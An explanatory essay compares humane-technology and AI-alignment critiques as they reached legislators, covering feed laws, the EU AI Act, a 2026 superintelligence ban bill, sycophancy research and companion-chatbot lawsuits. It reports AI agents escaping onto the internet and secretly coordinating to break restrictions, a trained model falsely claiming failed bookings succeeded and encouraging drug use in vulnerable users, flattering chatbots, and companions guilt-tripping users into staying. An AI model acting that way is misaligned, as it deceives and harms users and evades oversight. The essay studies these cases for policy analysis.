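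The senators connected AI to their own record on social media. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said Congress must not repeat its mistake of delaying and disregarding the dangers. Josh Hawley said of the companies involved, "It's all the same people", and pressed Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic. Three of the five senators present (Hawley, Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn) had already written bills on social media. Because of this overlap, a different and more receptive group of legislators probably does not by itself explain why the humane-technology critique was heard first.

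In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and it includes prison sentences of up to 20 years. Axios, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

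*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Sanders and Casar, responds to the fears of alignment researchers without requiring alignment. According to the sponsors' summary, it defines superintelligence to include any AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The definition would cover such a system even if it did exactly what its users wanted.

Rep. Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, a House bill, comes closer to the researchers' own agenda. According to Sherman's office, it would fund research on how to detect AI systems that form their own goals and how to prevent them from doing so. Like Horvitz and Brockman in 2016, Sherman is asking mainly for research.

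### Did it take a child?

One common explanation is that the humane-technology critics could point to identifiable victims, above all children. John Thune opened the 2019 hearing with two news stories, according to his office. One was about YouTube ignoring internal warnings over toxic videos, including disturbing ones aimed at children. In the other, YouTube's recommender system had automatically played a video of children in a backyard pool to people who had been watching sexual material. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Jon Tester spoke about his eight-year-old grandchild, who did farm chores only when Tester threatened to take the phone away. These were actual cases that people could understand without a theory of optimization, whereas Horvitz's example in 2016 was a hypothetical car.

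If concern for children was decisive, measures that protect only minors should get further than similar measures for everyone. In the United States, they mostly have. New York and California passed laws on children's feeds, while the SMART Act, which also covered adults, never left committee. Thune's bill covered adults too, but it passed the Senate only in a package with protections for children.

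The European Union is a counterexample. Its Digital Services Act gives adults as well as children the option of a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Neither the 2023 hearing nor the superintelligence bill was mainly about children. Hawley listed workers first and "kids" second among his priorities for AI legislation.

American law may also make legislators seem more focused on children than they are. A state can defend a speech restriction more easily if it protects minors, so a legislator who worries equally about adults still has a reason to write a bill about teenagers. Concern for children therefore helps explain which American bills became law, but it explains less about why legislators first took an interest.

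### A company to blame and a feature to ban

The humane-technology critique also gave senators a named company to question about its product and something to prohibit. After Google denied using persuasive technology at the 2019 hearing, Brian Schatz asked, "did you just say Google does not use persuasive technology?" At the 2016 hearing, by contrast, the witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI were there to advise on how to promote AI.

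Legislators can name autoplay or infinite scroll in a bill, and an inspector can open the app and look for it. If California had turned the tenth Asilomar principle into a law with fines, a prosecutor would have had to say what a feed's goal was, whose values it should match and how closely. Researchers who study feeds still disagree about all three questions.

The Kids Online Safety Act complicates this explanation. The Senate passed it overwhelmingly even though its duty of care doesn't depend on a list of banned features, but the House later dropped the duty. Stephen Wolfram's 2019 proposal to write an outside company's rule into a feed's objective fits the explanation better. None of the main bills adopted it, perhaps because objectives are harder to regulate than features such as buttons.

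Russell acknowledged in 2023 that nobody knew how to write a safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to define the less advanced systems that might lead to them. He instead offered a list of unacceptable behaviours, such as a system copying itself or breaking into other computers. Any system that did these things would have to come off the market.

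Three years later, Sanders and Casar tried to define the earlier systems anyway. Their bill would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify its own functions. Naming specific characteristics makes the bill look more like one about autoplay, but these are much harder to check. Autoplay is either on or off, while even a chatbot that can bluff at poker has some capacity to deceive humans, and the department enforcing the law would have to decide how much capacity to allow.

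### Feeds as high-risk AI in Europe

The European Union came close to regulating feeds as AI systems. On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its amendments to the proposed AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. One amendment added the recommender systems of very large social media platforms to the list of "high-risk" uses. Companies with systems on that list have to assess and manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

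Such rules avoid much of the problem with the Asilomar principles. The law only has to identify the type of system and set out what its maker must do, without defining a good feed or requiring proof that a company exploited anyone. The company then has to look for the harms itself.

The amendment also suggests that legislators would act even when the issue didn't involve children or a particular button. Davis Wright Tremaine's *European Union AI Amendments Approved* (2023) lists it directly after an entry for AI systems intended to influence elections or voting, which suggests that members of the Parliament were thinking about democracy. Russell told the Senate that the vote partly reflected concern about manipulation.

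The final AI Act left these recommender systems off the list, even though the proposal to include them covered identifiable companies and an easily recognized type of system, and had a large majority in one chamber. The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* summarizes the remaining areas as biometrics, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management.

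The amendment may have failed because the Digital Services Act already required the same platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Deloitte (2023) discussed the two laws together before the negotiations began, and a negotiator could reasonably have asked why a feed needed two sets of risk assessments. But lobbying or a trade for another amendment could have led to the same result, and the final text alone doesn't show which was the cause.

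Keeping the amendment would not have changed feeds yet. Under the deal The Next Web describes, the obligations for listed high-risk uses will apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. The same deal would let the EU's AI Office supervise AI systems built into very large platforms, according to DLA Piper (2026). This would give a specialist AI regulator some authority over platforms, but feeds would stay off the list.

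Existing law has generally made the humane-technology critique easier to act on. Lawyers can use product liability against autoplay, and New Mexico used its consumer-protection law against Meta. Blumenthal and Hawley took a similar approach to AI in 2023, when their first joint bill aimed to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. But legislators can also write a new law for a new subject, as the EU did with the AI Act.

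### Insiders, a film and the scandals of 2016 to 2018

*The Social Dilemma* doesn't explain why legislators heard this critique first. Netflix released the film in September 2020, more than a year after senators had introduced the SMART and DETOUR Acts, so it can't have caused the first bills, though it may have helped later ones.

Harris's influence is harder to assess. His 2019 testimony came too late to prompt Thune's bill or the DETOUR Act, but he had been campaigning in public for years, and any senator's staff could have seen his talks. He also told legislators that only external pressure, including pressure from policymakers, had changed how companies behaved, a claim they had reason to like. Horvitz and Brockman were insiders too, but they still worked for their organizations and were asking for support.

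By 2026, the alignment account had industry insiders who asked for restrictions. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the superintelligence bill and said of the risks that "we shouldn't be playing such games". An engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, also supported it. Insider support was not enough to give the bill good prospects.

The timing suggests that the scandals drew legislators' attention to the critique. Time Well Spent began in 2013, but the main congressional bills on persuasive design came only in 2019. In between, Russian operatives used Facebook to try to influence the 2016 US presidential election, and in 2018 the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" hearing took place three weeks after the 2016 election, before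 most details of the Russian operation were public, which may be why Horvitz's warning about undetectable manipulation attracted so little interest.

However, those scandals were about propaganda and personal data, while Hawley's bill was about endless scrolling. The scandals better explain why senators had become willing to act against Facebook and Google than why anyone wanted a stopping point after three minutes of scrolling.

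A scandal also came before the superintelligence bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an incident made public in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet by themselves, sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders and Casar announced their bill in early September.

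The 2023 hearings followed the release of a product, not a scandal. Blumenthal had opened an earlier hearing with an AI imitation of his voice reading text ChatGPT had written, and he said people at home in Connecticut kept calling AI "scary". So a demonstration that legislators can hear for themselves might be enough to interest them, even without a disaster.

### What alignment researchers asked for

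Legislators are unlikely to act on a problem that nobody asks them to address. In their 2019 post on recommender systems, Vendrov and Nixon named the Center for Humane Technology as an organization trying to improve companies' incentives, but said they knew of no non-profit working on the technical problem of aligning these systems. They estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide worked on it full-time. They listed regulation among the possible remedies, but only briefly, as one way to give companies better incentives.

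Their economic reasoning also favored funding research before lobbying for legislation. They thought companies would adopt aligned recommender systems once someone had shown that such systems were practical and profitable, and that a research field of 10 to 30 people could make that happen three years sooner.

They also thought far more was at stake in future AI. They estimated the healthy life lost to badly aligned feeds at a million years annually, and put the figure for risks from advanced AI at 3 billion. Both numbers are very rough, but a researcher who believed them would consider the second problem 3,000 times as large and would probably spend any meeting with a senator on it. Russell's long written testimony mentions feeds only as one item in a list of current risks and in a short example later on.

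Alignment researchers also took part in policymaking. By 2023 Russell was working with the OECD, UNESCO and three other bodies, and he had given extensive analysis to the early drafters of the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute had promoted the Asilomar principles, which California endorsed. What alignment researchers asked for seems to have mattered more than how many of them there were. They mostly sought research, shared principles or rules for AI in general, while the humane-technology critics complained about particular products that senators' families used every day.

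### What the public wanted

Legislators might have followed public opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage as AI develops. Digital manipulation was among the leading concerns, along with privacy, surveillance and cyberattacks. Value alignment ranked lower, but people thought all 13 were important.

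That order matches the order in which legislators acted, but it only weakly supports this explanation. In the survey, "digital manipulation" meant the use of AI to spread fake and harmful content online, which is closer to the scandals of 2016 to 2018 than to autoplay or streaks. Most respondents in 2018 had probably never come across the phrase "value alignment", so a lower rating for it might reflect unfamiliarity.

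According to Our World in Data, 73% of Americans in a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The two surveys used different questions, so they can't show how much opinion has changed. The poll does show that a large majority can share a fear while a bill addressing it has little chance of passing. Concern about an issue also doesn't always affect how people vote.

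### Telling the explanations apart

Some of the measures can be compared on the two features that legislators had most control over:

| Measure | Only for minors? | Identifies a feature or type of system? | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Asilomar resolution (2018) | No | No | Adopted, but imposes no duties |
| SMART Act (2019) | No | Yes | Stayed in committee |
| EU option of a feed without profiling (2022) | No | Yes | Law |
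| Parliament's amendment on recommender systems (2023) | No | Yes | Left out of the AI Act |
| California's feed laws (2024 and 2026) | Yes | Yes | Law |
| Superintelligence bill (2026) | No | Partly | Not law |

Every measure in the table that became binding law identifies something a regulator can look for, but so do two that failed. A concrete target thus seems nearly necessary for a measure to become law, but not sufficient. This is the best-supported explanation, and it is consistent with the fact that most of alignment researchers' requests lacked such a target. The scandals remain a plausible explanation for the timing. The film and ignorance of alignment do not explain the first bills.

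The successful American state laws on feeds all concerned children, targeted concrete features and had favourable law behind them, so the effects of these three factors are very hard to separate. The effects of the scandals and the critics' campaign are also hard to separate, because both peaked at about the same time and concerned the same companies.

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could send state legislators short descriptions of a bill and ask whether they would support it, randomly varying the person harmed (a 14-year-old or a 40-year-old) and the cause (autoplay or a feed with the wrong objective). If children matter most, both versions with the 14-year-old should get more support, and if a concrete feature matters most, both versions with autoplay should. The answers would be hypothetical, and a legislator can support a bill in a survey without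 putting any effort into it.

Drafts and emails from the offices of Thune, Fischer and Warner could show whether their staff were reading Harris or reacting to Cambridge Analytica. Notes from the final negotiations over the AI Act could show whether negotiators dropped the Parliament's amendment because of the Digital Services Act or traded it for another concession.

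## Chatbots described in both vocabularies

Legislators encountered feeds and advanced AI as separate subjects, but a chatbot belongs to both. It is an AI system that a company trains towards an objective and an app that competes for people's time. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users explain its flattery in both ways. Some blame a training method that rewards whatever people prefer, while others think the company makes ChatGPT flatter them on purpose to keep them coming back, as social networks do.

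Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Agreement alone is not sycophantic, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as sycophantic only when a chatbot endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

### How approval turns into agreement

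A chatbot's underlying model first learns to predict text and then to imitate examples of good answers. Many companies add a third stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers by how likely people are to prefer them, and the company trains the chatbot to give high-scoring answers. Those scores are a proxy objective, much like the predicted clicks and replies used to rank a feed.

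Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how this stage can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. In their idealized version, training changes the probability of each answer according to its reward:

**new probability ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)**

Here β measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose a user says something false, and the model originally agrees 40% of the time and corrects the user 60% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, so the usual statistical model gives that answer a reward about 0.2 higher than the correction.

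| Training pressure (β) | Chance that the chatbot agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 97% |

The raters' preference stays at 55% throughout, and only the pressure changes. If the raters had slightly preferred corrections, the same process would have made the chatbot more honest. So the method can magnify a small bias in what people reward, but it doesn't favour flattery on its own. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in the models and datasets they tested.

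### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT replied "I am so proud of you" to one user who wrote about stopping medication and going through a spiritual awakening.

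By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began moving all users back to the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

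Before the release, a few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company released the model based on the trial results, which it later described as the wrong decision. It then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when users' ratings look good.

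This is OpenAI's own account, and readers can't tell from it how much the thumbs-up data contributed compared with the other changes. But the episode closely resembles what happened with Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" score. Both companies trusted a measure of what users responded to, and gave it more weight than doubts raised internally. Facebook kept its score for years, while OpenAI withdrew its update within days. One reason may be that users could see the fault in a single chatbot answer and post a screenshot of it, but could learn little about how Facebook's ranking worked from a single feed.

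### Training a model on simulated users

OpenAI used user ratings as one signal among several. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied what could happen if a company relied on such ratings much more heavily. Experimenting on real people would have raised ethical problems, so they had a separate language model play the users. They took a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, then repeatedly let it talk to the simulated users and trained it on their positive and negative ratings.

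In one setting, the model's ticket-booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users wanted support for something harmful, and the model learned to encourage them. It told a taxi driver who was trying to give up methamphetamine that he needed some to get through the week.

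Few real users would reward advice like that, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the therapy users exploitable, for example by making them gullible or heavily dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and to give everyone else suitable advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

This result should concern both kinds of critic. The system finds vulnerable people and exploits them, as the humane-technology critics fear, though nobody designed it to. The result also suggests that a company could see average satisfaction improve and miss the harm.

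Two obvious fixes worked poorly. Mixing in safety training data did little, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. After conversations that another AI judged harmful were filtered out, the model stopped lying about bookings but began talking people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

The experiments show that a model can learn this behaviour, but not that any company's chatbot has. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some of the simulated users exploitable, and simulated users may be easier to manipulate than people. But the model got its rewards within one or two exchanges by exploiting weaknesses its users already had, so it did not need to plan far ahead, as a feed would to gain from shifting users' preferences.

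### Newer evidence on where sycophancy comes from

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured sycophancy in commercial chatbots and its effects on people. The 11 models tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only cases in which the forum had decided that the poster had. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

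In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more strongly that they were in the right, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair things. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the feature that causes harm "also drives engagement", a claim that would fit in Harris's testimony. However, they asked participants whether they would return and did not measure how many did.

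Two later papers question how much of this sycophancy comes from training on approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models at each stage of training. After learning to imitate good answers but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

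Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, examined people's preferences in three large datasets. People favoured more agreeable answers, but only weakly, and often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. The results also depended on who was asked and how. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on a public website that compares chatbots clearly preferred the more agreeable answers. In a dataset that sampled people in five countries to capture diverse values, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable ones.

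These findings don't fit well with a simple account in which users demand flattery and training supplies it. They are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' mechanism, since a weak preference can have a large effect under enough pressure, but in Yang and colleagues' three models that effect was mostly small. The example answers might also pass on sycophancy from older models, because developers often use existing models to write them. If so, approval could still be the original source. None of the three models was ChatGPT, and a company that rewards its models for thumbs-up from its own users could get a different result.

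Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect in models that had already been trained. Placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Harris had worried about platforms' hidden models of their users, which he compared to voodoo dolls. In this study, a profile made chatbots more sycophantic even though nobody had retrained them to use it that way.

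### Companions that make it hard to leave

The humane-technology critique starts with what a chatbot does to keep people talking. Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* presents AI chatbots as the latest products built to harvest attention. Its clearest examples are companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character and remember earlier conversations.

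Some companion chatbots send messages such as "I miss you" to people who have stopped using them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 243* (2025). In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users told interviewers that their companions often expressed needs, which made the users feel responsible for the companions. One woman's companion kept asking for reassurance that she loved it.

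*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes an audit of six companion apps, which found that five responded to goodbyes with manipulative messages. Some messages appealed to guilt or the fear of missing out, and others described physically holding the user back. These tactics increased engagement in a sample of the general population. They work rather like streaks, except that leaving seems to hurt someone's feelings instead of resetting a count.

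It is less clear that companions are addictive or make people unhappy. The California committee cited an estimate that Character.AI's average user spent about two hours a day on the service, comparable to TikTok use, but long use alone doesn't show addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with a companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

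*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, which the researchers link to less contact with other people. Only 439 of the 1,182 users answered the second survey, though the researchers adjusted for this. Unhappy people may also be more likely to keep using a companion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds mixed results and no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. As with social media, modest or mixed average effects could hide severe harm to a few people.

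### The lawsuits over Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after forming a close attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents her, says he used the app compulsively, slept badly and became isolated. It also alleges that chatbots sent him romantic messages, urged him to stay "loyal", and kept bringing up suicide after he raised it.

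According to its *Litigation Case Study*, the Center for Humane Technology served as an expert consultant to Garcia's lawyers, researched how Character.AI had designed the product, and briefed the legal team on the technology.

In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the claim that the chatbot was a defective product. Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that Conway was not prepared to rule that "words strung together by an LLM" were protected speech. Lawyers suing over a feed usually blame features such as autoplay, because other people made the videos. Character.AI's own software produced the messages, so the lawyers had less need to separate the design from the content.

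In September 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) filed three more suits, including one for the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado. Other families have sued OpenAI. Meetali Jain, the Tech Justice Law Project's founder, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026) that around 250 people had contacted her organization about harms they attributed to chatbots, which she called "social media on steroids". Her count includes complaints that have not been proven.

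In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle several suits, including some over the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. So no jury decided whether Character.AI's chatbot contributed to Setzer's death, whereas the Los Angeles jury did reach a verdict about Meta and YouTube.

### Borrowed words

By 2025 each side was using the other's language. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company does not measure success "by time spent or clicks" and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. This resembles Williams's thinking in 2013. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

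In the same statement, OpenAI says it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. But return visits also measure engagement, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments people were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them. A rise in daily users could therefore mean better help or more flattery. OpenAI also says people will subscribe for the long term if ChatGPT genuinely helps them. Ted Sanders makes the same argument about Netflix, and OpenAI's version has the same weakness.

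California legislators drew on both accounts for Senate Bill 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. The original bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving minors "rewards" at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more engagement. The rule targeted the kind of variable rewards that Skinner studied. A later version extended it to companion chatbot users of any age. In its July 2025 analysis of the bill, the Assembly's privacy committee supported the rule by citing research on sycophancy and quoting the methamphetamine advice from Williams and colleagues' alignment experiment.

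The rule would have been hard to apply beyond clear cases such as unprompted "I miss you" messages, the committee's example, because any good conversation is somewhat unpredictable and a chatbot that asks a follow-up question encourages a response. CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) shows that legislators later deleted the rule and kept a duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might reasonably think otherwise. The industry objections the committee printed concerned the bill's scope, audits and enforcement, so they don't explain the deletion.

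California's governor approved the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* on 13 October 2025. The bill requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

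Joe Edelman, who helped create Time Well Spent with Harris and Williams, went on to the Meaning Alignment Institute, whose name combines the humane-technology movement's concern with how people want to live with the vocabulary of AI research. The Center for Humane Technology took up AI as generative models spread in the 2020s, and now says it offers "the same diagnosis" for AI as for social media. In *The CHT Perspective*, it blames "misaligned incentives" and mentions "manipulative AI chatbots" and "runaway frontier models" in the same sentence.

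A diagnosis based on incentives fits companion chatbots that make users feel guilty for leaving. It fits the ChatGPT update less well, because OpenAI withdrew a version that its trial users had liked. The model also behaved in ways OpenAI says it did not intend, and even with better incentives, the company would still have had to work out which reward signal to change.

### A distressed user at one in the morning

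Suppose Nadia, who is 19, has been talking to a companion chatbot about a break-up since 11 p.m. At 1 a.m. she writes that she should sleep. The chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her and asks what her boyfriend said next, and she keeps talking until 3 a.m.

That reply is wrong under both descriptions. A humane-technology critic would ban goodbyes that play on guilt, add a place to stop, and change a business model that profits from the extra two hours. An alignment researcher would ask what training had rewarded. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimized for users' well-being, warns that users' short-term approval can conflict with their long-term interests. On that view, the company should judge the conversation partly by how Nadia feels about it the next day or month, and test the chatbot separately on vulnerable users.

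The advice differs more when the chatbot behaves differently:

| What the chatbot does | Humane-technology advice | Alignment advice |
|---|---|---|
| Helps Nadia think clearly for three hours | Suggest a break | Change nothing if she would still endorse the time later |
| Tells her she did nothing wrong, then says goodnight | Little in the interface to change | Train and test against inappropriate agreement |
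| Receives a message that she is thinking of suicide | Interrupt and give her a crisis line | Do whatever is most likely to get her help, even if that means talking for longer |

In the first case the alignment advice is better in principle, because the length of a conversation is a poor measure of its value. But the company would have to know what Nadia will think later, and it can't learn that from the conversation. A reminder is crude, but it is easy to provide and leaves the decision to her. California's law would not require one for Nadia, because she is an adult.

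Humane-technology critics overlook the second case. Cheng and colleagues found effects from a single conversation, so even a short session with no tricks to prolong it can leave someone less willing to make peace. They also found that telling people whether advice came from an AI or a person made no significant difference to how much it affected their sense of being right or their willingness to repair things. So the notice in California's law may stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a human, but it probably won't protect them from flattery.

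The third case is the hardest. According to the California committee's analysis of the July 2025 draft, a company's procedure must include "immediate interruption of the interaction" and information about crisis services. An inspector could check that this happens. But if Nadia has told nobody else, ending the conversation could leave her alone at the worst moment. The alternative is to rely on the chatbot's judgment, and Williams and colleagues' experiments give good reason to distrust that judgment if the company trained the chatbot on users' approval. In those experiments, the model did the most harm to the users who depended on it most, and standard tests did not reveal the harm.

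A company could give a user in crisis the crisis line immediately and let the conversation continue while she contacts someone. California's law allows this because it requires a referral to a crisis service but does not require the chatbot to stop talking.
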